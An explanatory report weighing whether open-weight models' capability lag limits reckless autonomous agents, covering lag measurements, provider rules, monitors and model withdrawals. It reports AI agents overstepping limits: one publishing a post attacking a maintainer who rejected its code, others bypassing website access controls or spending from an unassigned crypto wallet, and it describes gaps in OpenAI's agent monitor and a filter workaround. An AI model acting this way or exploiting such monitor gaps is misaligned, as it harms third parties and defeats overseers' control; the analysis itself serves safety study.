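# The capability lag of open-weight AI models as a buffer against reckless autonomous deployment

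## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An open-weight AI model has published weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights stay inside companies. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

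Some people find the lag reassuring. They worry about users who give AI systems more freedom to act than is wise, and they reason that the most reckless of these users end up on open-weight models, which no company controls. Because those models are less capable, they argue, the lag acts as a buffer that keeps these users from delegating to the most capable AI.

### Weights, closed models and agents

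Developers train a large model by repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide. Anyone who has the finished weights can copy them for almost nothing.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface that the developer or its partners run. The company offering the model (the provider) can log what users send, refuse some of it, change the model overnight or close an account. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works at the AI company Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open-weight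 model to owning. Kostanyan puts three providers' share of American enterprises' use of such programming interfaces at roughly 88%.

Developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training data and much of the code, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source". Outsiders can change the model but could not rebuild it. The weights are what matter for questions of control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms do little to restrain users. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

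Developers cannot take back weights once they have released them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can send a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Users can also remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model. As Bengio and colleagues explain, they can retrain it on harmful examples or delete the code that blocks harmful requests. The level of capability available without supervision can therefore stop rising, but it cannot fall.

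An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software around the model, called the harness, gives it a goal and a list of possible actions, such as opening a web page, running a command or sending an email. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. OpenClaw is one such harness, which Willison (2026) describes as an open-source tool that connects to messaging platforms and runs on the owner's own device. The model may not run on that device. A user can connect a closed model, an open-weight one, or several in turn, so running an agent at home does not by itself put it beyond a provider's reach.

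### Recklessness and malice

Reckless deployment means giving an agent broad access and open-ended goals with little checking, though not necessarily with any intent to harm. In February 2026, for example, an agent running on OpenClaw offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain. After Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him and linked to it in reply. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, describes an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the changes, and Willison's post of the same name gives the same sequence of events.

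The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh passed on their explanation in a further post, *The Operator Came Forward* (copied on the Longterm Wiki). The operator had set the agent up as a social experiment, to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. They gave it its own accounts and a sealed-off virtual machine to protect their personal data, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared and did not explain why. The operator was careful about some risks, but these precautions protected only the operator.

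In malicious misuse, the user intends harm. A standard example is a phishing attacker who has a model scan social media for personal details, pick out employees of a large company, write each of them a convincing email and then exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. Such an attacker will pay, wait and remove safeguards to achieve this. A careless user mostly takes the easiest path, so a modest obstacle that would not stop a criminal may change what that user does.

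Greater capability also affects the two cases differently. It makes the attacker more dangerous fairly directly. For the careless user, it increases the damage an agent could do but may also reduce the number of mistakes.

### The argument at full strength

A company that sells access to a closed model has reasons to restrict its users. Its reputation is at stake, courts and regulators can hold it accountable, and it can see much of what its customers' agents do. Someone who wants an agent to run for weeks with a bank card, a mailbox and no approvals will keep running into the company's limits. Users can remove any limit on an open-weight model that runs on their own hardware, so the people most willing to take risks tend to move to open-weight models without anyone having to plan or enforce it.

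The least supervised agents tend to run on open-weight models, which lag behind the most capable models of the day. Careful users and defenders therefore have the stronger tools. When a reckless agent does go wrong, its weaker abilities keep the accident small, and people can learn from it before anyone makes the same mistake with a more powerful agent.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) makes a closely related argument about AI that improves itself. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent or long-running enough to do this, while the models inside frontier laboratories are far ahead and probably pulling further away. This supports the claim that a lag exists, but leaves open whether careless people are limited to the weaker models. A hobbyist cannot use a laboratory's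 internal model either, so the relevant comparison for the buffer argument is between open-weight models and closed models available to the public.

The argument is part of a wider view that separates an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world. The fullest statement of that view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and divide the fear of advanced AI into two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they would block the first step by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Their proposed methods include giving each system only the access its task needs, making actions reversible,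 monitoring, and hardening whatever an agent might damage.

Reckless deployment means giving an AI agent power carelessly. An operator who gives an agent a bank account, for example, increases its power without changing its capability. The buffer argument assumes that careless operators will do this, and relies for safety on their agents being less able to use that power than frontier models would be.

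Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the lag. Much of their confidence comes from how organisations adopt technology, since a system has to prove itself in minor roles before they trust it with consequential ones. A hobbyist can skip this step, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a control failure by "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lead to catastrophe, for example if an agent escaped and copied itself. Their remedy is resilience, the capacity of society to absorb harm. They reject policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, partly because such policies leave everyone exposed once weights leak. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong. So a reader can accept the distinction between capability and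 power and still think the lag is a poor safeguard.

### A limit on strength, or a delay

The claim that reckless agents run on lagging models can be read in two ways, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the lag limits strength, so reckless agents are weaker than other people's agents at any given date. The second is that the lag is a delay, so reckless agents eventually reach every level of capability, but later.

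Let F(t) be the capability of the best closed model at time t, and let L be the lag, so that the best open-weight model has capability F(t − L). The limit on strength is F(t) − F(t − L), which depends on how fast the frontier moves as well as on L. The delay is L, so if closed models cross some danger threshold at time T, open-weight models cross it at T + L.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models on a benchmark can stay the same while the time available to prepare shrinks sharply. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task an agent can complete doubles every six months and that open-weight models are twelve months behind. Open-weight agents can then complete tasks a quarter as long as frontier agents can. If progress speeds up so that the doubling takes two months, and the lag shrinks to four months, open-weight agents can still complete tasks a quarter as long, but the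 warning time has fallen from a year to four months.

Both readings have precedents in research on how AI spreads. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models the effects of cheaper training. An "access effect" lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" raises what every actor can achieve with the same investment. In its worked example, the largest investor reaches a capability first and an actor with a moderate budget reaches it later, while the leaders move on to a substantially higher level. The model concerns who can afford to train. Publishing weights makes the spread more abrupt, because once one developer releases them, everyone with the hardware to run them has the capability.

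If the lag is understood as a delay, it is close to what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* defines this as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its becoming widely accessible. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is concerned with deliberate attackers, but the timing works the same way for careless users. A delay of this kind protects people only if someone uses the time.

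### The premises, and what falls without them

The argument needs six things to be true.

1. Closed providers restrain reckless use. If they do not, careless people can run agents at the frontier, and the lag has no bearing on them. One permissive provider with a leading model would be enough, since users can move. Spreading an agent's work over several companies, as the operator in the matplotlib case did, also weakens whatever each of them can notice.

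2. The least cautious users therefore rely on open-weight models. This could fail harmlessly, if such users stay with closed models and put up with the limits; the providers' controls would then be doing the protecting, and the lag would deserve no credit. It could also fail because people who trust an agent too much seldom think of themselves as reckless, and simply pick whichever model works best. In that event the worst delegation does not run on weaker systems, and the central conclusion is false.

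3. Open-weight models lag. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year in February 2026. If it closes, the limit on strength and the delay disappear together.

4. Users cannot easily get round the lag. Thieves might copy a closed model's weights, developers might train a model on a stronger one's outputs (a technique called distillation), and users might make up the difference with a better harness or with many agents at once. The gap between published models would remain, but it would overstate the protection.

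5. A weaker agent does less harm. If that is wrong, the limit on strength loses its value and could even become a hazard, because a weaker agent may misread more instructions or fall more readily for commands that an attacker has planted in a web page. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can damage a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change. The delay would survive for those harms that only a highly capable agent can cause.

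6. The delay is long enough to matter. It has to be compared with adaptation time, the time that defenders and institutions need to prepare for a capability once they know of it. If the delay is much shorter, harm arrives before the defences do. Careful users would still hold the stronger models, which is worth something wherever defence depends on being ahead.

Most of these premises hold to some degree, and how fully they need to hold depends on the kind of harm. If reckless agents mainly do damage that adds up over many incidents, such as deleted files, leaked passwords and smeared volunteers, then moving half of them onto weaker models could help with about half of the problem. If the danger is a single agent that nobody can stop, the most capable agent in careless hands matters far more than the average, and one user who evades a provider's controls is enough to reduce the effective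 lag to zero.

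## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best public closed models by about three to seven months on most measures, though reasonable methods give estimates from two to ten months. No current estimate for the largest open-weight models supports the older belief that the lag is a year or more.

### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite score that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach its level on the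 index.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but the closed score it matched was now 29 days older. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then falls, so it is lowest on release days. Release-day figures are suited to forecasting when an ability will first become freely available, while an average over many days better describes what a careless user can run at a typical moment.

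The answer also depends on which open-weight models count. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same level. A company that excludes Chinese models would therefore face a lag of about six months. A hobbyist who wants the strongest agent that no provider controls has little reason to exclude them.

All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the abilities that open-weight models have now, not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points against Kimi's 337, and nobody yet knows when an open-weight model will reach 368. Treating 64 or 93 days as the warning time for the next dangerous ability assumes that the next catch-up will take about as long as the last.

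### The lag in general ability

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured the lag twice with its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them, so a plain average would mislead. Epoch instead gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the index:

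predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to catch up with the frontier (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. The gap on a given day averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

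The four-month estimate uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. If an open-weight model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these resamples, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The four-month figure is probably the better one for safety planning, because an agent nearly as capable as a closed model may be able to do the same damage.

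The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The October study averaged over capability levels, while the May study averaged over days, and four months is well within the October study's interval.

### Why the tests disagree

Estimates of how far Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged behind the best closed models at its release in July 2024 range from zero to more than a year. Epoch's index rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, while Raschka's method gives a lag of 71 days. The longest estimate comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that require careful thought. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, and that Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so.

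Part of the spread comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch counts a statistical tie as a match, and Llama scored two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, and Llama came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, so the chart may not go back far enough to show an earlier match. The rest of the spread comes from differences in the tasks tested. A model can match the frontier's average score on many familiar tests and still be a year behind on unfamiliar ones.

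DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, shows the same pattern. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, counting from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched that advance after 11 months.

Public benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Developers can accidentally train on the public questions or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch notes that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, and suspects that the models' developers tune more aggressively for the public ones.

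In the first half of 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by roughly eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and four to six months on nine public ones. These figures are based on how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The private figure may be somewhat too high because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

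Open-weight models also seem further behind on practical work than the headline figures suggest. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on the clearly defined tasks but poorly on those that needed judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. An unsupervised agent does this kind of work, so the lag that matters for reckless deployment is probably closer to the private-benchmark figure than to 64 days.

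### From more than a year to a few months

The belief that open-weight models trail the frontier by a year or more was reasonable when people formed it. Estimates from 2024 ranged from 5 to 22 months. DeepSeek-V2, for example, matched GPT-4 on Epoch's index about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but only if a tie counts as a match.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each generation. They divide the field into an early period, a reasoning period that began with o1-preview and an agentic period that began with Claude Opus 4.5. They chose benchmarks suited to each period and ran most of the tests themselves. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5.

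The halving of the catch-up time depends on which model marks the start of the agentic period. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the period starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores leave things out. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

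Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also sees open-weight models gaining. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trend lines to data from METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In this fit, open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model has a 50% chance of finishing a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model has the same chance of finishing one of about seven hours. In the buffer argument, this gap is the current limit on the strength of open-weight models, and it is modest.

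Mozilla also estimates that the task length of open-weight models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. Such extrapolations have a poor record, though. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited overall score, and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

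The evidence fits a lag that fell sharply until the beginning of 2025 and has since fluctuated within a range of a few months. For leading open-weight models, in order of release, Raschka lists lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is not a steady decline. On both the public and the private tests among the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards.

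The lag on a particular skill can also differ from the average. In September 2026, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### The lag in cyber skills

A runaway agent would be much harder to stop if it could break into computer systems. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in this ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

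AISI gave both models 70 short tasks that test separate skills, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. It rated 18 tasks as solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 25 as apprentice level, 19 as practitioner level and 8 as work for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

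At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the test with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was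 released seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then.

AISI says open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the range, so AISI's estimate applies to the best open-weight model, not to open-weight models in general.

The range resembles the work of an unsupervised agent more than a short task does, so the longer lag there somewhat supports the buffer argument. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one step or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined user might find them slightly closer to the frontier.

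The open-weight models were also much cheaper. The table compares each with the closed model it matched on the short tasks. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag | Cost per task (open / closed) | Cost of a 100-million-token range run (open / closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
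| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, where prices may differ. Even so, someone willing to accept a five-month lag could buy the same short-task performance for about a forty-fifth of the price.

Other testers got results close to AISI's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. Epoch's general index contains almost no security tests, so Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best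 closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is longer than AISI's four months on short tasks partly because the two were measured differently. AISI measured the time between release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already in use by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so its lag at release was closer to four or five months.

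Anthropic described the same model in more alarming terms. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present GLM-5.3 as able to build complete, sophisticated attacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had first announced five months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch's index places GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can have the same dangerous ability as a stronger model without matching it overall. The date a model gains such an ability matters more than how far the model remains behind the frontier.

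### Unreleased models and home computers

Every figure so far measures the lag from a closed model's release, but the company has the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic had finished training Mythos by mid-February 2026, about 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. If the finished model was already as capable as Fable 5, Amazon Ergo reached that level about nine and a half months after Anthropic did, compared with a gap of six months between the release dates.

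This correction lengthens the delay but does not change the limit on strength, since the public cannot use unreleased models. The extra months help defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming or gives them early access, as Anthropic did when it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software.

Another correction is needed because the leading open-weight models are so large. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to save space, it takes up about 550 gigabytes of memory, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32. Running an agent on a gaming PC therefore requires a model roughly thirty times smaller.

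Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch found that they matched the frontier within a year or less. Scores that Epoch published in May 2026 put the lag at about ten months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025 with 147.3. Epoch's average lag for the best open-weight models of any size, under the same strict rule, was six months. The estimate for the small model is rough, since its score could plausibly lie anywhere between 141 and 151, and compressing a model to fit a home machine usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

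A lag of ten months to a year is therefore still realistic for an agent that runs entirely on an ordinary home computer. To cut the lag to three months, its owner has to buy or rent far more powerful hardware, or use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers.

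## Do closed providers restrain reckless autonomous use?

The capability lag of open-weight models limits a careless agent owner only if closed models are hard to use carelessly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google block or punish many of the harmful things an agent might do, but they leave its owner largely free to decide how much access it gets and how long it runs unsupervised.

### What the rules ask of a careless owner

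Most of the providers' usage rules concern people who mean harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (current version effective 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas) bans weapons work, malware, fraud, election disinformation and covert tracking, among other things. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of how the policy applies to agents, starting with surveillance and unauthorised data collection.

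The policy's short passage on agents goes further, requiring users to ensure that their agents comply with all the rules, including when they act through browsers, tools and connected systems. An owner can therefore break a rule without intending to. Had the matplotlib agent run on Claude, its attack on Shambaugh would probably have counted as shaming or harassing an individual, and the operator would have been responsible. But the policy does not forbid leaving such an agent unsupervised for six days.

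Anthropic has stricter rules for hardware that could injure someone when Claude's output drives it and no human approves each command. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic drops. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits on things like speed, force and temperature. Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in limits and could cause discomfort or inconvenience at worst. An owner can let Claude run a thermostat without these controls, but would need them for a motorised gate that could crush somebody.

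The machinery rules address accidents directly. So does the requirement that a qualified person review medical advice, personal advice to buy or sell investments, and certain other recommendations before anyone acts on them. Read literally, the review requirement forbids an owner with no financial training from letting Claude pick and buy shares unattended.

Anthropic has no comparable rule for mailboxes, files or servers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which a user gave an agent SSH access, which allowed it to run commands on a computer remotely, and the agent's changes left the computer unusable. A user could lose a computer the same way today without breaking any of Anthropic's rules.

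OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI means steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas such as finance, medicine and law. Its older guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), specifically told users not to automate stock trading. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans automated decisions in similar areas that seriously harm individual rights and are made without human supervision. This protects people judged by someone else's system, such as job applicants and tenants, but does not obviously cover an owner who gambles with their own savings. OpenAI's wording leaves that case unclear.

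For everything else, the companies make supervision the customer's job. In the December 2025 terms for Google's Gemini Enterprise, the customer is "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and for everything the agents do. Google has similar terms for Antigravity, its tool for building software with agents. Such clauses assign blame for accidents. They may make a company with lawyers more careful, but a hobbyist who doesn't expect an accident has little reason to read them.

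### Identity checks, filters and monitoring

Identity checks can obstruct someone with a reason to hide, but a careless owner with a real name and a working credit card passes them. Anthropic lets security and biology specialists apply for looser filters through verification programmes, and OpenAI requires users of ChatGPT agent to be at least 18. OpenAI also requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, since a middleman could hide the person running the agent.

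Classifiers, automated filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are more useful against carelessness because they respond to content and depend less on the owner's motives. An agent that starts attacking a server while pursuing a harmless goal can trigger the same filter as an agent whose owner ordered the attack.

Providers run their strongest filters in only a few areas, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that company staff, outside organisations and two governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much. But a filter built to stop cyberattacks will not stop an agent from deleting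 its owner's photographs or sending an ill-judged email to all the owner's contacts.

Account monitoring covers more activity than a single request. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. Both companies describe this work mainly as a search for misuse.

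OpenAI has added a monitor to guard against accidents by agents running on its Astra models. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the monitor pauses or ends a session when the agent may have misread its instructions while moving or opening sensitive data, or while making destructive changes. The owner can then read an explanation and compare it with what they wanted. Sometimes they can let the agent continue, but the monitor stays on and may pause it again.

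The monitor has large gaps, which OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes. It runs while the agent acts, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the session does not reverse it. Coverage also depends on the programming interface. Through OpenAI's Responses interface, the monitor can halt an agent if the harness preserves the conversation in one of three specified ways. Otherwise it can only send an alert, and only to customers who have set alerts up. It does not cover the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply there. A home-built harness could therefore go unmonitored without its owner knowing that the monitor exists.

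The monitor also relies partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra showed a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

Better detection would still not catch reckless instructions, because the monitor checks whether an agent has departed from what its owner wanted. If the owner wrote "run my business and don't bother me", little the agent does would count as a departure. Loose instructions also seem to make matters worse. According to AiNews, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and found that models can be too eager to work around restrictions, particularly when the user's request inadvertently encourages it.

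### Limits, bans and withdrawal

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given period. It restrains an agent stuck in a loop, whatever the owner intended, and makes very large fleets of agents harder to run, but it does little to stop an agent that can erase a database with one command.

Anthropic can respond to a suspected violation with a warning, slower or limited service, a suspension or a permanent ban. A warning may be the most useful response to carelessness, because a careless owner did not want the harm and may change course on hearing about it. A criminal is more likely to try another account, which Anthropic also prohibits. The provider usually needs a sign of trouble before it acts, and by then the agent may have done its damage. A banned owner can also take the same harness to another company the same day.

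The most drastic step is to withdraw a model from everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

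The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind. The government did not explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's filters, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied, but objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any workaround.

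The strongest evidence for the claim that closed access restrains reckless use is what happened when access to Fable 5 was cut off. Every agent that depended on it lost its model, including those whose owners had stopped paying attention. If agents built on a closed model began copying themselves or breaking into hospitals, its provider could cut them all off within hours of deciding to. Nobody could do this to an open-weight model, because downloaded copies would keep working.

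The cut-off still has limits. A harness that can switch models could continue with another, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout. The withdrawal also affected careful users and defenders as much as anyone else. Officials acted over a suspected jailbreak, not a runaway agent. A government or company that has to disconnect every customer to reach a few will not do so often. By early September, Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1.

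### Restrictions on OpenClaw

Providers acted against personal agents in 2026, but mainly over how those agents connected. On 9 January Anthropic began blocking outside tools that posed as Claude Code, its own coding program, according to AI Hackers. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* dates a change in the consumer terms to 18 February and describes the change as centred on authentication, the way a user logs in. In the November policy, Anthropic lists unauthorised services that route requests through consumer subscriptions as an abuse of its platform, alongside stolen payment methods. Google names OpenClaw in its Antigravity terms, and anyone who connects it using an Antigravity login is in breach and may lose the account.

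These rules fit a concern about cost much better than a concern about safety. A flat monthly subscription fee makes sense for a person who types questions, but an agent can work through the night and use far more computing for the same fee. The rules depend on how the customer logs in and pays, not on how much access the agent has or whether anyone checks its work. Under Anthropic's policy, an owner can still connect OpenClaw through the API, pay by use, and give it the same mailbox and bank card.

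Safety may have played some part. A tool that poses as Claude Code makes it harder for Anthropic to tell what kind of activity it is monitoring, and a provider that controls the harness can build approval steps into it. But neither reason explains why Anthropic would allow the same agent at a higher price.

The restrictions may still affect careless owners, whatever the motive behind them. An agent that runs all day is expensive when its owner pays by use, so some people will run it less or give up. Others will look for something cheaper, and the cheapest capable models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, have open weights. Careless owners may therefore move to open-weight models more often because of price than because of any safety rule.

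### When the provider is careless

OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt the buffer argument's assumption that the provider is the cautious party. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models ignored instructions or took unauthorised actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

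In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It did so even though its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. Grades shape what a model learns to repeat, but a second model, which OpenAI was using to grade the work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

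In another case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. It had reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

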